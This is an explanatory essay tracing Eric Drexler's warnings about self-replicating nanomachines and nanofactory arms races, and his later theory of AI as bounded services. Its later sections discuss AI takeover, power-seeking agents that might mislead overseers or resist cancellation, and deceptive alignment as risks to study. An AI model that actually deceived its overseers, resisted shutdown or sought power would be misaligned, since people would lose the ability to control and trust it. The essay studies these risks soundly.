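# Eric Drexler on the risks of nanotechnology and of AI, from 1986 to the present

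## Drexler's 1986 warning about replicating machines and thinking machines

K. Eric Drexler (born 1955) is an American engineer and writer who proposed that people could one day manufacture large objects with machines the size of molecules. He published the idea in a scientific journal in 1981 and presented it to a general audience in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In that book he warned that machines able to copy themselves might destroy life on Earth, a scenario now known as "grey goo". He joined a research programme at Oxford in 2011, and over the following decade artificial intelligence (AI) became his main subject. He had already named AI as a threat to life in 1986, in the same sentence as the self-copying machines.

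### Atomically precise manufacturing

Drexler's proposal is now called atomically precise manufacturing (APM). Machines a few nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) would build large products by guiding reactive molecules into place, with every atom in its designed position. He first called this "nanotechnology". After scientists began using that word for many other things, including carbon nanotubes, he switched to "molecular manufacturing" to keep the long-term goal distinct.

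Drexler envisions a nanofactory, a machine that would sit on a desk or fill a larger space. To make a laptop, for example, the owner would load a data file describing it, as with a 3D printer, and connect a supply of simple chemicals made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Inside, rows of molecular devices would each grip a molecule from the supply, and tiny motors and gearboxes would bring it up against a growing part at the one spot where it should react. Other devices would join small parts into larger ones, and conveyors would carry these onward until a finished laptop came out. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a study for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, reports this general design as Drexler described it to the researchers.

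The machinery in a nanofactory would determine where each molecule reacts and in what order. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random in a flask, and a chemist steers the outcome by choosing which molecules go in. Drexler worked out the consequences of controlling position in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He calculated that such devices could position molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre, perform more than a million operations a second each, and together assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours. Their small size makes this speed possible, because a moving part a million times smaller can go through its cycle a million times as often, which raises the output per kilogram of machinery by the same factor.

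Drexler's 1986 warning in *Engines of Creation* was about the assembler, a small, self-contained, mobile machine that could build a great many structures, including another assembler. He regards his analysis of that machine as less certain than his later analysis of atomically precise manufacturing (APM).

### A replicator against the biosphere

In Chapter 11 of the book, "Engines of Destruction", Drexler begins his argument by comparing assemblers to living things. Both could run on sunlight or fuel and make more of themselves from common materials. But evolution has confined life to one set of parts: DNA, RNA and the ribosome, the structure in a cell that builds proteins. An engineer with assemblers could pick better parts.

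Drexler thought that machines with better parts could outcompete more refined rivals even if their design was crude. He compared the first assembler-based replicators to early transistor computers, which soon beat the most advanced vacuum-tube computers because their components were superior. The replicators might likewise beat organisms refined over billions of years. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants with foliage that nothing could eat. Tough artificial "bacteria" that ate almost anything could spread on the wind like pollen and, in his words, "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

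The estimate of "days" is based on arithmetic in an earlier chapter. Drexler imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms that places a million atoms per second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, roughly as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. If every copy also copies itself, the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines, whereas the original alone would have made only 36 copies. The machines would weigh more than a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two, though the chemicals would run out long before then.

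Such growth leaves very little time to respond. When the replicators have used up a thousandth of whatever they feed on, a loss that might easily escape notice, they are only ten doublings from using all of it. At the rate in Drexler's example, that takes less than three hours. The replicator in his example floats in a bottle of ready-made ingredients. One that lived on leaves and soil would grow more slowly, because it would have to find its material, break it down and travel to the next patch. But Drexler was worried about an unprepared society, and even a much slower replicator could spread faster than such a society could respond.

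People who followed Drexler's ideas were already calling this the "gray goo problem". He explained in the book that the replicators did not have to be gray or gooey. The name was meant to convey that replicators able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass, and that their success in spreading would not make them valuable.

Drexler concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers", but he did not ask readers to give the technology up. According to Rudy Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler thought assemblers were inevitable, so he urged society to study the consequences early and set up ways to keep the technology in benevolent use. Much of chapter 11 is therefore about how to build reliable systems, and much of the rest is about governments. A state that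 got assemblers first could multiply its weapons faster than any rival. A replicator used as a weapon would need only a speck of ordinary elements, whereas a nuclear arsenal needs rare isotopes and heavy industry. Drexler told Smalley in 2003 that he had argued "from the beginning" for vigorous research by the United States and its allies because of the potential for abuse, so the 1986 warning was also an argument for developing assemblers before rivals did.

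### Thinking machines in the same chapter

Drexler opens "Engines of Destruction" by calling "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" basic threats to people and to life on Earth. He goes on to say that machines are evolving faster than people and seem likely to surpass them within a few decades. His ties to AI research make the pairing of the two threats less surprising. When the book came out, he was a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and Marvin Minsky, one of the laboratory's founders, wrote the foreword.

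Drexler's warning builds on chapter 5, "Thinking Machines", which distinguishes two abilities that are both called "intelligence". Technical AI would deal with the physical world, mainly by designing things. Social AI would deal with human minds and could pass for a person in conversation. Drexler expected technical AI to matter enormously even if social AI never arrived. As an early sign of it, he cited Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had found new designs for things as different as electronic circuits and war-game fleets.

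Speed was again central. Drexler estimated that hardware built by assemblers could run a brain-like system about a million times faster than a brain, so a year of an engineer's thinking would take about half a minute. He also thought each technology would help advance the other, since assemblers would make better computers and automated engineers would design better assemblers. Together they would amount to a machine that designs and builds whatever its owner asks for. Drexler compared it to the genie of legend, including the genie's dangers.

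In chapter 11, Drexler attributed the danger from AI largely to the people who control it. He observed that bombs can only destroy, whereas molecular machines and AI systems could help a government infiltrate, seize and run a territory. Rulers have always needed subjects to work and fight for them, but replicating assemblers and advanced AI might remove that need. He feared that a totalitarian state would then get rid of its people.

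AI was among Drexler's concerns from the start, but his warning about replicators was more concrete. He described how they could cause a disaster, how fast they would multiply, and how it would end. He also predicted that thinking machines would be very powerful and worried about who would control that power, but he offered nothing as definite as the arithmetic of doubling. This difference helps explain why the public remembered "gray goo."

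### Whether anyone could build it

All of this assumes that the machines are possible, and scientists have never agreed that they are. At the request of the US Congress, a committee of scientists and engineers examined the question in the National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee noted that molecular machinery would need a very low error rate, a very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. It named no specific flaw in Drexler's technical arguments that the machinery could reach all three, but this should not count for too much, because it gave the subject only about four pages. It also had almost no experimental evidence. A calculation can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it, and the tools for making these structures did not exist. The committee placed Drexler's work in the tradition of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky,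 who analysed space travel by rocket in 1903. It concluded that the attainable speed, error rate and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments that would connect with the theory.

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, went further and held that assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he had argued that a machine placing atoms one by one would need many tiny fingers around each reaction, that the fingers would be too fat to fit, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied in the 2003 exchange that this was a "straw man". He had always proposed positioning whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and need no fingers to hold them. Smalley then asked what would replace the fingers. He argued that something like an enzyme would need water, and that chemistry in water cannot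 produce steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would use conveyors and positioning devices, rather than enzymes or swarms of roaming nanobots, to bring chosen molecules together and keep unwanted ones apart. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces an unwanted reaction, and that the list of reactions that would work reliably might be very short.

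Drexler was right about the fingers, because Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler had not proposed. The last objection does apply to what Drexler proposed, and only laboratory work could show how long the list is. None of the five specialists Open Philanthropy consulted, who included Drexler, suggested that the exchange had settled the matter. Drexler has complained, with some justice, that other critics also attacked designs he had not proposed, but he gave them some grounds for doing so. In 1986 he used the phrase "universal assembler" in a heading and wrote that assemblers could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", though he noted elsewhere in the book that they would be unable to build some possible things.

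The physicist Richard Jones raised doubts that are harder to attribute to misreading. He and Drexler agree that the first step is to work with soft, biological materials such as DNA that fold themselves into shape. Drexler expects devices made this way to build stiffer and drier ones until the nanofactory is within reach. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones said it was completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, though he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. He also thought atomically precise manufacturing (APM) was unlikely to outperform organisms at their own tasks. This second doubt bears directly on grey goo, because Drexler's replicators were supposed to beat bacteria at living off the natural world and multiplying there. Transistors outperform vacuum tubes at switching, but it does not follow that machines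 with stronger parts would outperform microbes at surviving and multiplying in nature.

Nobody has built a nanofactory or an assembler of the kind Drexler described in 1986. In the 2015 study, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a fellow advocate of the technology, gave the shortest forecasts. They said that atomically precise manufacturing powerful enough to change society might arrive within a decade if substantial money and agreement on a route came first. The other three specialists expected it later. The decade has passed without the machines, but this is weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems, because neither condition held when Drexler made it and there was no focused research effort. Drexler blamed the slow progress on the lack of consensus, while Jones blamed the difficulty of the science.

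### From MIT to Oxford and RAND

| Year | Drexler's work and posts |
|---|---|
| 1986 | *Engines of Creation*, while a research affiliate at MIT |
| 1992 | *Nanosystems*, a year after his doctorate |
| 2004 | A paper with Phoenix on manufacturing without self-replicators |
| 2011 | Academic visitor at Oxford |
| 2013 | *Radical Abundance*, a popular book on APM |
| 2019 | *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report on AI for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) |
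| 2024 onward | FHI closes; later posts at RAND Europe and elsewhere |

Drexler was already working with Nick Bostrom's researchers in Oxford two years before he published *Radical Abundance*, his last book on nanotechnology. The dates therefore do not fit a change of career, which the table might suggest, in which he finished the book and then moved to FHI to work on AI. The Oxford Martin School's *Inaugural Lecture* (2011) was a talk that Drexler gave in Oxford on 10 November 2011. He was by then an academic visitor at the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, whose director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was also the founder and director of FHI. Anders Sandberg (2024), a long-serving researcher at FHI, counts the programme among the institute's own projects in his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and dates Drexler's arrival at FHI to 2011.

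Drexler still held the visitor's title in January 2015, when he spoke with Open Philanthropy's staff about the feasibility and risks of APM. He later became a Senior Research Fellow at FHI. He therefore turned to AI among colleagues he already had, and he kept making the case for APM well after he arrived.

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. In *About the Author*, an undated note on his newsletter's site, Drexler says he is a Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, part of the policy research organisation RAND, and focuses on the geopolitics of advanced AI and other transformative technologies. He also advises the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began inside FHI. GovAI's staff page *Eric Drexler*, current in 2026, lists his subjects as AI and molecular nanotechnology.

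## The engineering argument that nanofactories need not run wild

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a four-page paper, "Safe exponential manufacturing", in the journal *Nanotechnology*. Phoenix co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the technology's dangers. "Exponential" refers to factories that build more factories, so that output doubles again and again. Phoenix and Drexler argued that people could have this growth without building a machine able to copy itself unaided, so no such machine could escape by accident.

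### Copying with and without help

The paper's argument depends on distinguishing two abilities that are both called "self-replication". A self-replicator makes a complete copy of itself without outside direction, and a "free-range" self-replicator can do so in an unstructured natural environment, as bacteria do in soil. An autoproductive system can duplicate itself only with substantial outside help. For example, a blacksmith's tools can be used to make another set, but only if the blacksmith supplies the iron, the fuel and the skill.

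A nanofactory would be autoproductive, meaning it could make every part of a second nanofactory if someone sent it the design, kept it powered and supplied it with purified chemicals. It would stop if any of these were missing.

A free-range replicator would have to fit into a tiny package several abilities that a nanofactory lacks. It would have to feed on leaves, soil or seawater, and break these mixtures of many substances down into the few simple molecules it could build with. It would have to carry its complete instructions and a computer to interpret them. It would also have to move, because it would soon use up the material within reach. Robert Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes a similar list from Phoenix's group that also includes a shell to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light.

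The devices inside a nanofactory would be no better equipped to operate outside it. In its press release on the paper, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the Institute of Physics compared a robot arm taken out of the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. Phoenix and Drexler added that such systems need not be capable of "incremental mutation". Organisms evolve because they often survive copying errors and pass them on, but a factory that builds from a design file stored elsewhere has no genes to pass on.

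This is a strong argument about accidents. A faulty nanofactory might overheat or turn out defective goods, but no fault would give it the ability to move around and digest leaves. Engineers also wouldn't have to build a replicator to develop a nanofactory, since the early machines would be tools that could not operate by themselves.

### Why a factory would outproduce a swarm

Manufacturers might still build replicators if these were the better way to make things. Drexler was interested in self-copying early on because one molecular machine makes almost nothing. Suppose a single fabricator places a million carbon atoms every second. In a year it places about 32 trillion atoms, which weigh about 0.6 billionths of a gram. Making one kilogram would take about 1.6 trillion fabricators working for a year, or about five thousand trillion working for 10,000 seconds.

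Nanotechnology requires too many molecular machines for anyone to build one at a time, so machines have to make them. In Drexler's 1986 scheme, each assembler would copy itself. In a nanofactory, no single device needs this ability, because the factory as a whole can make the parts for another factory.

The factory would also waste less. A free-floating assembler has to contain its own computer, instructions, power supply and shell, and reproduce all of them each time it copies itself. In a factory, many devices can share one control system and one supply of clean chemicals, and each can specialise in a single repeated motion. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the factory in *Nanosystems* as dividing the work among ten stages, each with bigger machines than the last.

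No one can yet measure how much better the factory would be, but the comparison does not depend on Drexler being right about feasibility. An artificial replicator of the kind he described in 1986 would need molecular fabrication machinery, as a factory would, plus a metabolism, a computer and a means of travel. If the factory turns out to be impossible, the replicator is even less likely to be feasible.

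Phoenix and Drexler concluded that developers can avoid accidental runaway replication altogether, because they never need to build anything capable of it. They wrote that someone could still build a dangerous replicator on purpose, though "with great difficulty and little incentive", and that its construction "can and should be prohibited". They considered non-replicating weapons a greater danger, since these would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.

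### Fast growth without replicators

Such weapons are more alarming because the factories that make them could multiply quickly. On the figures in *Nanosystems*, a production system could double in under 10,000 seconds. At 10,000 seconds per doubling, thirty doublings would take about three and a half days and multiply a one-kilogram factory about a billionfold, into a million tonnes of factories. If their owner then switched them to making weapons, they could produce a million tonnes of weapons every three hours. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix gave a slower example, in which a factory that copied itself once a day would yield a billion factories in a month.

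The figure of three and a half days reflects only the limits of the machinery. A real programme would take longer, because someone would have to deliver a million tonnes of purified chemicals, generate the power and carry away the waste heat. The last doubling alone would use half of the material. This dependence on supplies distinguishes the factories from grey goo, because their operator can stop them by closing a valve, though a government that wants the weapons will not do so.

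Drexler described what such a government might make in *Big nanotech*, an article for The Guardian in October 2013. He imagined arsenals with millions of cruise missiles, each carrying up to millions of drones no larger than wasps, which could spread out, wait, watch and act when triggered. A million one-tonne missiles would weigh as much as the factories in the example above produce in one three-hour run. He also pointed out that equipment for separating uranium isotopes might become as easy to make as a plastic gadget from a 3D printer. None of these products has to feed itself or reproduce, because the factory can make more.

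### Someone might build one anyway

The efficiency argument explains why a manufacturer would choose a factory over a swarm, but it applies much less to someone who wants to cause harm and does not care about efficient production. Drexler (2004) overstated the case in *You have been 'grey gooed'* when he wrote that there was "no incentive for anyone" to do the difficult engineering a runaway replicator would require. Phoenix's own group, in a passage Freitas quotes, named two possible incentives. One is blackmail, since cleaning up even a single outbreak would be expensive. The other is whatever drives people to write and release computer viruses, often for no practical gain.

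Freitas, who worked at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in California and shared Drexler's belief in the technology, objected that free-range replicators may be undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary, but someone might still build them. In 2000 he had proposed that governments ban experiments with machines that forage and copy themselves in the wild, while allowing safer kinds of manufacturing, and he noted that Phoenix and Drexler had since partly echoed this. He argued that a small criminal minority ignores every ban, so he also wanted monitoring to detect an outbreak early and defences ready before one began. He opposed a ban on the whole field because he expected it to fail and to hold back mainly the responsible groups who might develop the defences.

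Freitas also thought engineers could make some replicators safe by design. A replicator might, for example, depend on instructions broadcast from outside or on a "vitamin" not found in nature. Like the nanofactory, these designs protect against mistakes by people who want to be safe, but not against a builder who leaves the safeguards out.

In 2014 Phoenix still did not consider grey goo the main threat, because it would serve no practical purpose and would require several hard advances, but he thought it likely that someone would eventually try to make it. He expected other dangers from APM to arrive significantly earlier. Drexler answers the problem of malice in the same way, arguing that other dangers are more likely and will come sooner because weapons are easier to build than grey goo and states will pay for them.

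The reply is convincing that wasp-sized drones would come before replicators that can feed on their surroundings, because the drones are far simpler machines. But it gives no reason to think that such replicators will never be built, and nanofactories might bring them closer. Phoenix observed that nanofactories would let designers build and test prototypes much faster, which would help someone designing a replicator as much as anyone else. The factory's safe design cannot prevent that, so prohibition and defence are still needed. Richard Jones's doubt that artificial machines could outcompete microbes offers some further reassurance, but the 2004 paper does not make that argument.

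### "Slays grey goo myths"

The press treated the paper as a recantation. The Institute of Physics announced that Drexler had slain the "myths" of grey goo and now "admits" that self-replicating machines are not vital. The BBC's headline was "Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, used the milder title *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). The *Sydney Morning Herald* reported him as saying that there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology", but two sentences later it mentioned the "far more serious danger" of powerful non-replicating weapons.

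Drexler pointed out that contradiction in *Times Higher Education* the same month. He called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" but added that runaway replication broke no physical law. He also wrote that the change was not new, since studies of molecular manufacturing had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than ten years earlier. The factory in *Nanosystems* supports this. The headlines correctly reported that he no longer wanted to manufacture things with replicators, though that news was twelve years old. They were wrong that he had stopped worrying. In December 2001 he had told a symposium on terrorism that the technology had "extreme upsides, extreme downsides", in remarks the Foresight Institute republished.

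In the same article, Drexler wrote that he did not regret describing the danger, because he still thought it would have been irresponsible to advertise the benefits without the risks. But he regretted the name, and wrote that the scenario would have attracted less attention if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He also wished he had begun to describe desktop factories sooner, so that people would picture a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet instead of a swarm. He believed the image of the swarm had done real damage, because scientists in other areas of nanotechnology had tried to distance themselves from it by denying that his original ideas were sound. He concluded that the chief danger lay in "what people choose to do with powerful new technologies" in a world of economic and strategic competition.

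Drexler's first book contained a scenario in which replicators destroy the biosphere within days. The book therefore does not support his later claim in *No gooey nonsense* (Drexler, 2008), a short comment on a journal article, that the goo scenarios were "popular fantasies" that had grown out of "quite different statements" in the book. His 2004 description of the scenario, as a worst case he had sketched so that readers would weigh the risks, is more accurate.

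By then Drexler's public warnings were about weapons. Siegel (2007), in *The stealth threat*, interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists worried about nuclear weapons. They discussed how nanotechnology might create "a miniature arms race", how science and industry could prevent the misuse of manufacturing, and which threats the public should watch.

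### *Radical Abundance* and the arms race

In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler still held that factory-based nanotechnology was unlikely to produce runaway replicators, but he gave much more space than before to the harm that could follow if the technology worked exactly as intended. The book has chapters called "Managing a Catastrophic Success" and "Security for an Unconventional Future".

"Catastrophic success" is mainly economic. If factories in a box can make most goods cheaply from common elements, demand could collapse for many natural resources, and for conventional products and the labour that goes into them. A blogger at World Transformed compared this to manufacturing, farming and energy all going through what digital copying did to the music business, at the same time. People would have more goods, but many would lose their livelihoods before anyone had worked out how to manage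 the change.

The chapter on security covers what states could do with cheap, precise devices. Drexler estimated that one-gram machines with good sensors and powerful computers might cost a dollar per kilogram. At that price, $100 billion would buy roughly one for every square metre of land on Earth, enough for surveillance almost anywhere. Plentiful non-lethal remote-controlled weapons might also make governments more willing to use force. And because each generation of factories would help to build the next, a lead of a few months could grow into an overwhelming military advantage.

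Drexler developed the military argument in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (2013), a report he wrote with Dennis Pamlin, a Swedish specialist in sustainable development. Drexler and Pamlin expected governments to misjudge the technology repeatedly, overrating some new weapons, underrating others, and not knowing what their rivals had. They found the differences from nuclear weapons more instructive than the similarities.

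| | Nuclear weapons | Weapons made with APM |
|---|---|---|
| What a builder needs | Large special facilities and nuclear materials | Ordinary laboratories, design software and special design information |
| Estimating a rival's forces | Possible, because changes are slow | Difficult, because types and numbers may be unknown and change quickly |
| Deterrence | Relies on use being an unmistakable hostile act | Harder, because the products have civil and military uses of every kind |
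| Checking an agreement | Inspectors visit nuclear sites | States open up many areas of research |

Under these conditions, they wrote, potential threats "reach the existential level". Elsewhere in the report they mention threats to "continued existence at a national level", so they seem to have meant threats to the survival of states. That is a lesser danger than the destruction of the biosphere, but still a grave one. Drexler gave this warning nine years after newspapers reported that he saw nothing to fear.

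His remedy had changed too. In 2003 he had stressed vigorous research by the United States and its allies. Ten years later he and Pamlin considered two alternatives to an arms race, dominance by one country and joint development, and judged the second "by far the less risky course". They had held workshops in China, India, Japan, Europe and the United States, and they wanted scientists from rival countries to work together in the same laboratories so that each government could see what the others were doing. By 2014 Phoenix had reversed his earlier position and also favoured openness. He thought that gradual, public development by hobbyists and academics would be safer than a secret government programme. He feared that a state might attack a rival to stop it from getting the technology first, because weapons made in nanofactories would probably be much easier to use than to defend against.

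Cooperation would be hard to achieve for the same reasons that make it desirable. If ordinary laboratories are enough for the work and designs can travel as files, a government cannot easily tell whether its partners are also running a secret project. Shared laboratories would help only if states opened most of the relevant research, and did so before any of them believed it was ahead.

Drexler was also hopeful because he thought abundance would leave countries with less to fight over. The economist Robin Hanson, who calls Drexler one of his heroes, described this as wishful thinking in his Overcoming Bias post *My Critique Of Drexler*. Hanson argued that people who become much richer still want more, and that countries with less energy or poorer designs would still feel poor beside their neighbours and struggle to catch up.

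Hanson's other objection was that the book gave no argument that nanofactories would arrive suddenly, though he accepted that mature ones could make things very quickly. Jet aircraft can circle the world in a day or two, yet the first country to industrialise did not take over the world. If the technology improves gradually, rivals will have nearly equal factories at every stage and no country will get far ahead.

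The disagreement depends on whether there is a threshold. A factory that can make only nine-tenths of its own parts cannot double by itself, because it needs the rest from elsewhere. One that can make all of them can grow as in the example of the thirty doublings. A country that built such a factory a year before its rivals might gain a great deal from that ordinary lead, as Drexler feared. But if its factories still depended on scarce chemicals or slow construction, the advantage would be closer to what Hanson expected. Calculations about the finished machine cannot show which of these would happen.

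Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way to full nanotechnology since 1986, with no noticeable acceleration, and that one to three centuries remained. A reader commenting on Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias called this estimate reasonable if humans did the work, but said that sophisticated machine intelligence could make progress much faster.

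## Drexler's theory of AI and the systems built since

Marvin Minsky, who had written the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, also chaired Drexler's doctoral committee at MIT. Around 1990 they talked about how to make AI safe, and Minsky told Drexler to write the ideas up. Drexler recalled this in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk he gave at a 2018 effective altruism conference in London. He said he had only just finished writing up the ideas, after "decades of procrastination on something important".

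He also said that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that this had since reversed. That may explain part of the delay, but the theory he eventually wrote down draws heavily on how developers build modern machine-learning systems, which he could not have observed in 1990.

By the autumn of 2017, he had presented the argument at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. He also presented versions of it at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and at FHI. Researchers at leading laboratories therefore knew the argument before FHI published it in January 2019.

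### Superintelligence as a set of services

Drexler was responding to the account of advanced AI that his colleague Nick Bostrom gave in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would have reason to keep itself running, gather resources and stop anyone from changing its final goal, almost whatever that goal was. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence. If the machine could also improve its own design, it might soon be beyond anyone's control.

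Drexler thought this picture dated from a time when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so people reasoned from the only intelligent beings they knew, humans. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report with the same title as the talk, started from how AI is made.

AI research and development consists mostly of narrow, technical tasks, which developers can automate one at a time. Each task they automate speeds up the development of further AI systems, including systems that automate more of the research. This feedback accelerates progress without any single machine rewriting itself. Drexler expected this to be the most direct route to an "intelligence explosion", so he was not predicting slow progress.

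In the talk he gave two early examples. AI systems had recently begun to design neural networks better than human experts could. A senior person at DeepMind had also told him that choosing the settings for training a network would always need human judgement. Shortly afterwards, DeepMind published a method that chose them better than people did.

Developers would use each advance to offer more services, including the development of new services. The collection could then grow to cover nearly any task. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), and said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Some of the services would be agents, such as self-driving cars, which have to plan and act. But they would be products of the development process, which would not need an agent to drive it.

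He also distinguished two things that people call intelligence, a child's ability to learn and an expert's ability to do things already learned. In people the two go together, but developers can train an AI system, stop its learning and then put it to work. His favourite example was a superb translation system, which would need broad knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives but would still only take in one string of text and put out another. Drexler saw no reason to call such a system an agent.

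### A bridge designed without an agent

Translation is an easy case because nobody expects a translation system to seize power. Drexler gave a chapter to engineering design, which is a harder case because a system that understands the physical world and makes creative, large-scale plans looks much like the dangerous agent in Bostrom's book.

Suppose a city wants a bridge. One AI service could turn the council's wishes into a specification with a span, a traffic load and a budget. Several others could compete to propose designs. Another could calculate how each design would behave in high wind, and another could estimate the cost or predict residents' objections. The council and its engineers would choose a design or send the proposals back. Each service would do a limited job and stop. None would need the goal of getting the bridge built, which could give a machine a reason to mislead the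 council or resist cancellation.

Drexler argued that the councillors' involvement is part of what the client is paying for, even if it looks like a delay that a faster competitor would cut out. He reasoned that the client wants a bridge that suits the city and often cannot say in advance what that means. He also expected AI to help with the oversight. Software trained on text and video could learn to predict what people would approve of, and a planning system could consult it before proposing anything. When Drexler presented the idea at DeepMind, Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, remarked that the usual scenarios assume "superintelligence without common sense".

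### The dangers he accepted

In a chapter of the report titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks", Drexler wrote that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, strengthen people with bad intentions, disrupt societies and supply seductive or addictive products. He also wrote that researchers needed to study how to keep a collection of services from accidentally behaving like an agent. He expected self-modifying agents to become easier to build as the technology advanced, but hoped that the world would by then have superintelligent services to defend itself.

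When asked in 2018 to name the greatest AI threat of the next ten or twenty years, Drexler answered "instability". He described AI propaganda that swings elections, an arms race that leads to nuclear war, and a hacking system that someone releases on the world's computers. He worried less about whether companies could align their AI than about whether the companies themselves were aligned with the general good. He had already raised concerns about who controls the machines in his 1986 book.

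Drexler thought an AI takeover was worth worrying about but was not the main danger. He argued that any system trying to take over the world would have to overthrow the government of China, presumably on its first attempt, against surveillance and AI of unknown strength, and that an intelligent system would see this was a bad plan. The argument is persuasive while several powers have comparable AI. It is weaker if one system is far ahead of the rest, or if a system has no need to act soon.

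### Whether people would want agents anyway

In 2019, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and the blogger Scott Alexander published two of the best-known responses to the report. Both took the theory seriously, and both discussed pressures towards general agents. A single system that has learned many tasks can apply what it learned in one to another, and it does not have to pass work between dozens of separate parts. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a later review of the philosophical arguments, likewise concludes that on Drexler's model advanced AI need not be agentic or seek power, though there may be pressures in that direction.

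One source of pressure to build AI that pursues open-ended goals is that customers will pay for it. Someone who owns an online shop may want an AI that runs the shop and makes it more profitable, month after month, while she does something else, rather than one that gives her a menu of pricing strategies.

Drexler had already answered a version of this objection in the questions after his talk. "Agents are great," he said; the question was "what kind and for what scope". He expected bounded agents because the people at the top of an organisation do not want to give up their power, and because strategy usually unfolds slowly enough for them to choose among options. His example was a military commander who sets the trade-off between effect on the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion, and asks for plans that fit. Drexler also doubted that anyone could train one system to do everything,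 because he could not see what single measure of success would cover tasks as different as organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of a tennis-playing robot.

The point about power is persuasive in the case of generals and ministers, but the shop owner is paying to have decisions made for her. If her AI has to ask before changing prices, it will be slower than a rival's that doesn't. Large language models soon weakened the point about training. They learn by predicting the next piece of text, and this one measure of success taught them both chemistry and Greek, though not tennis.

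### His review after language models

OpenAI described GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after the report came out. In 2023, when the much more capable GPT-4 was in use, Drexler reassessed most of the report. He thought its general model still fitted the facts quite well, even though the technology had developed in a direction he had not anticipated.

| Argument in 2019 | Drexler's assessment in 2023 |
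|---|---|
| Learning and performing are separable | Confirmed: models learn a great deal without acting in the world |
| AI can learn to predict what people approve of | This had happened |
| Broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task | Confirmed, though the methods for keeping models on task were flawed |
| Specialised systems would provide specialised services | One general model could provide many services, though developers still adapted it to particular jobs |
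| A general agent would be a more complex thing to build than a set of services | Significantly weakened, but not refuted |
| General agents offer no compelling advantage | He still knew of no good argument for them, but they looked easier to build than he had thought, and likely to be built |

The last two rows matter most for safety. In 2019 one could hope that general agents would stay rare because they were hard to make and not worth making. By 2023 Drexler had largely given up hope that they would be hard to make. He also worried that because language models have learned to imitate all kinds of people, one could readily act out the part of a power-seeking machine, whether or not it had a rational reason to seek power.

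Drexler insisted that he meant to add to the study of dangerous AI agents, not replace it. But he expected the main threat to come from people who misuse AI out of irresponsibility, malice or a desire for power.

### "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything"

In November 2025 Drexler returned to the question of motives in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an essay for his newsletter (Drexler, 2025). He argued that people expect an intelligent machine to want to survive because every intelligence they have met came from biological evolution. An animal that failed to preserve itself left no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else about animals.

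When developers train an AI model, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting text, answering questions or following instructions. Engineers then keep the designs and training methods that work. Neither process rewards a system for continuing to exist. Drexler compared this selection to breeding domestic animals, which people select for being useful and pleasant, often at the expense of their ability to live in the wild. He called the usual outcome "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

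On this view, instrumental convergence is a sound idea, but only for systems that act on a lasting final goal. Drexler complained that many writers drop this condition and apply the idea to anything sufficiently intelligent.

The essay is more qualified than its title. In a note, Drexler listed several ways AI systems could still come to pursue goals or protect themselves: training through extended interaction with an environment, imitation of the people in their training text, designs with persistent goals, and economic pressure, to which he added "beware!" He called these risks "contingent" because they arise from choices that people can make differently, whereas a drive built into intelligence itself would be much harder to remove. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he conceded that the 2025 essay's title "drops important qualifiers" and counted deceptive alignment,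 in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, among the real risks.

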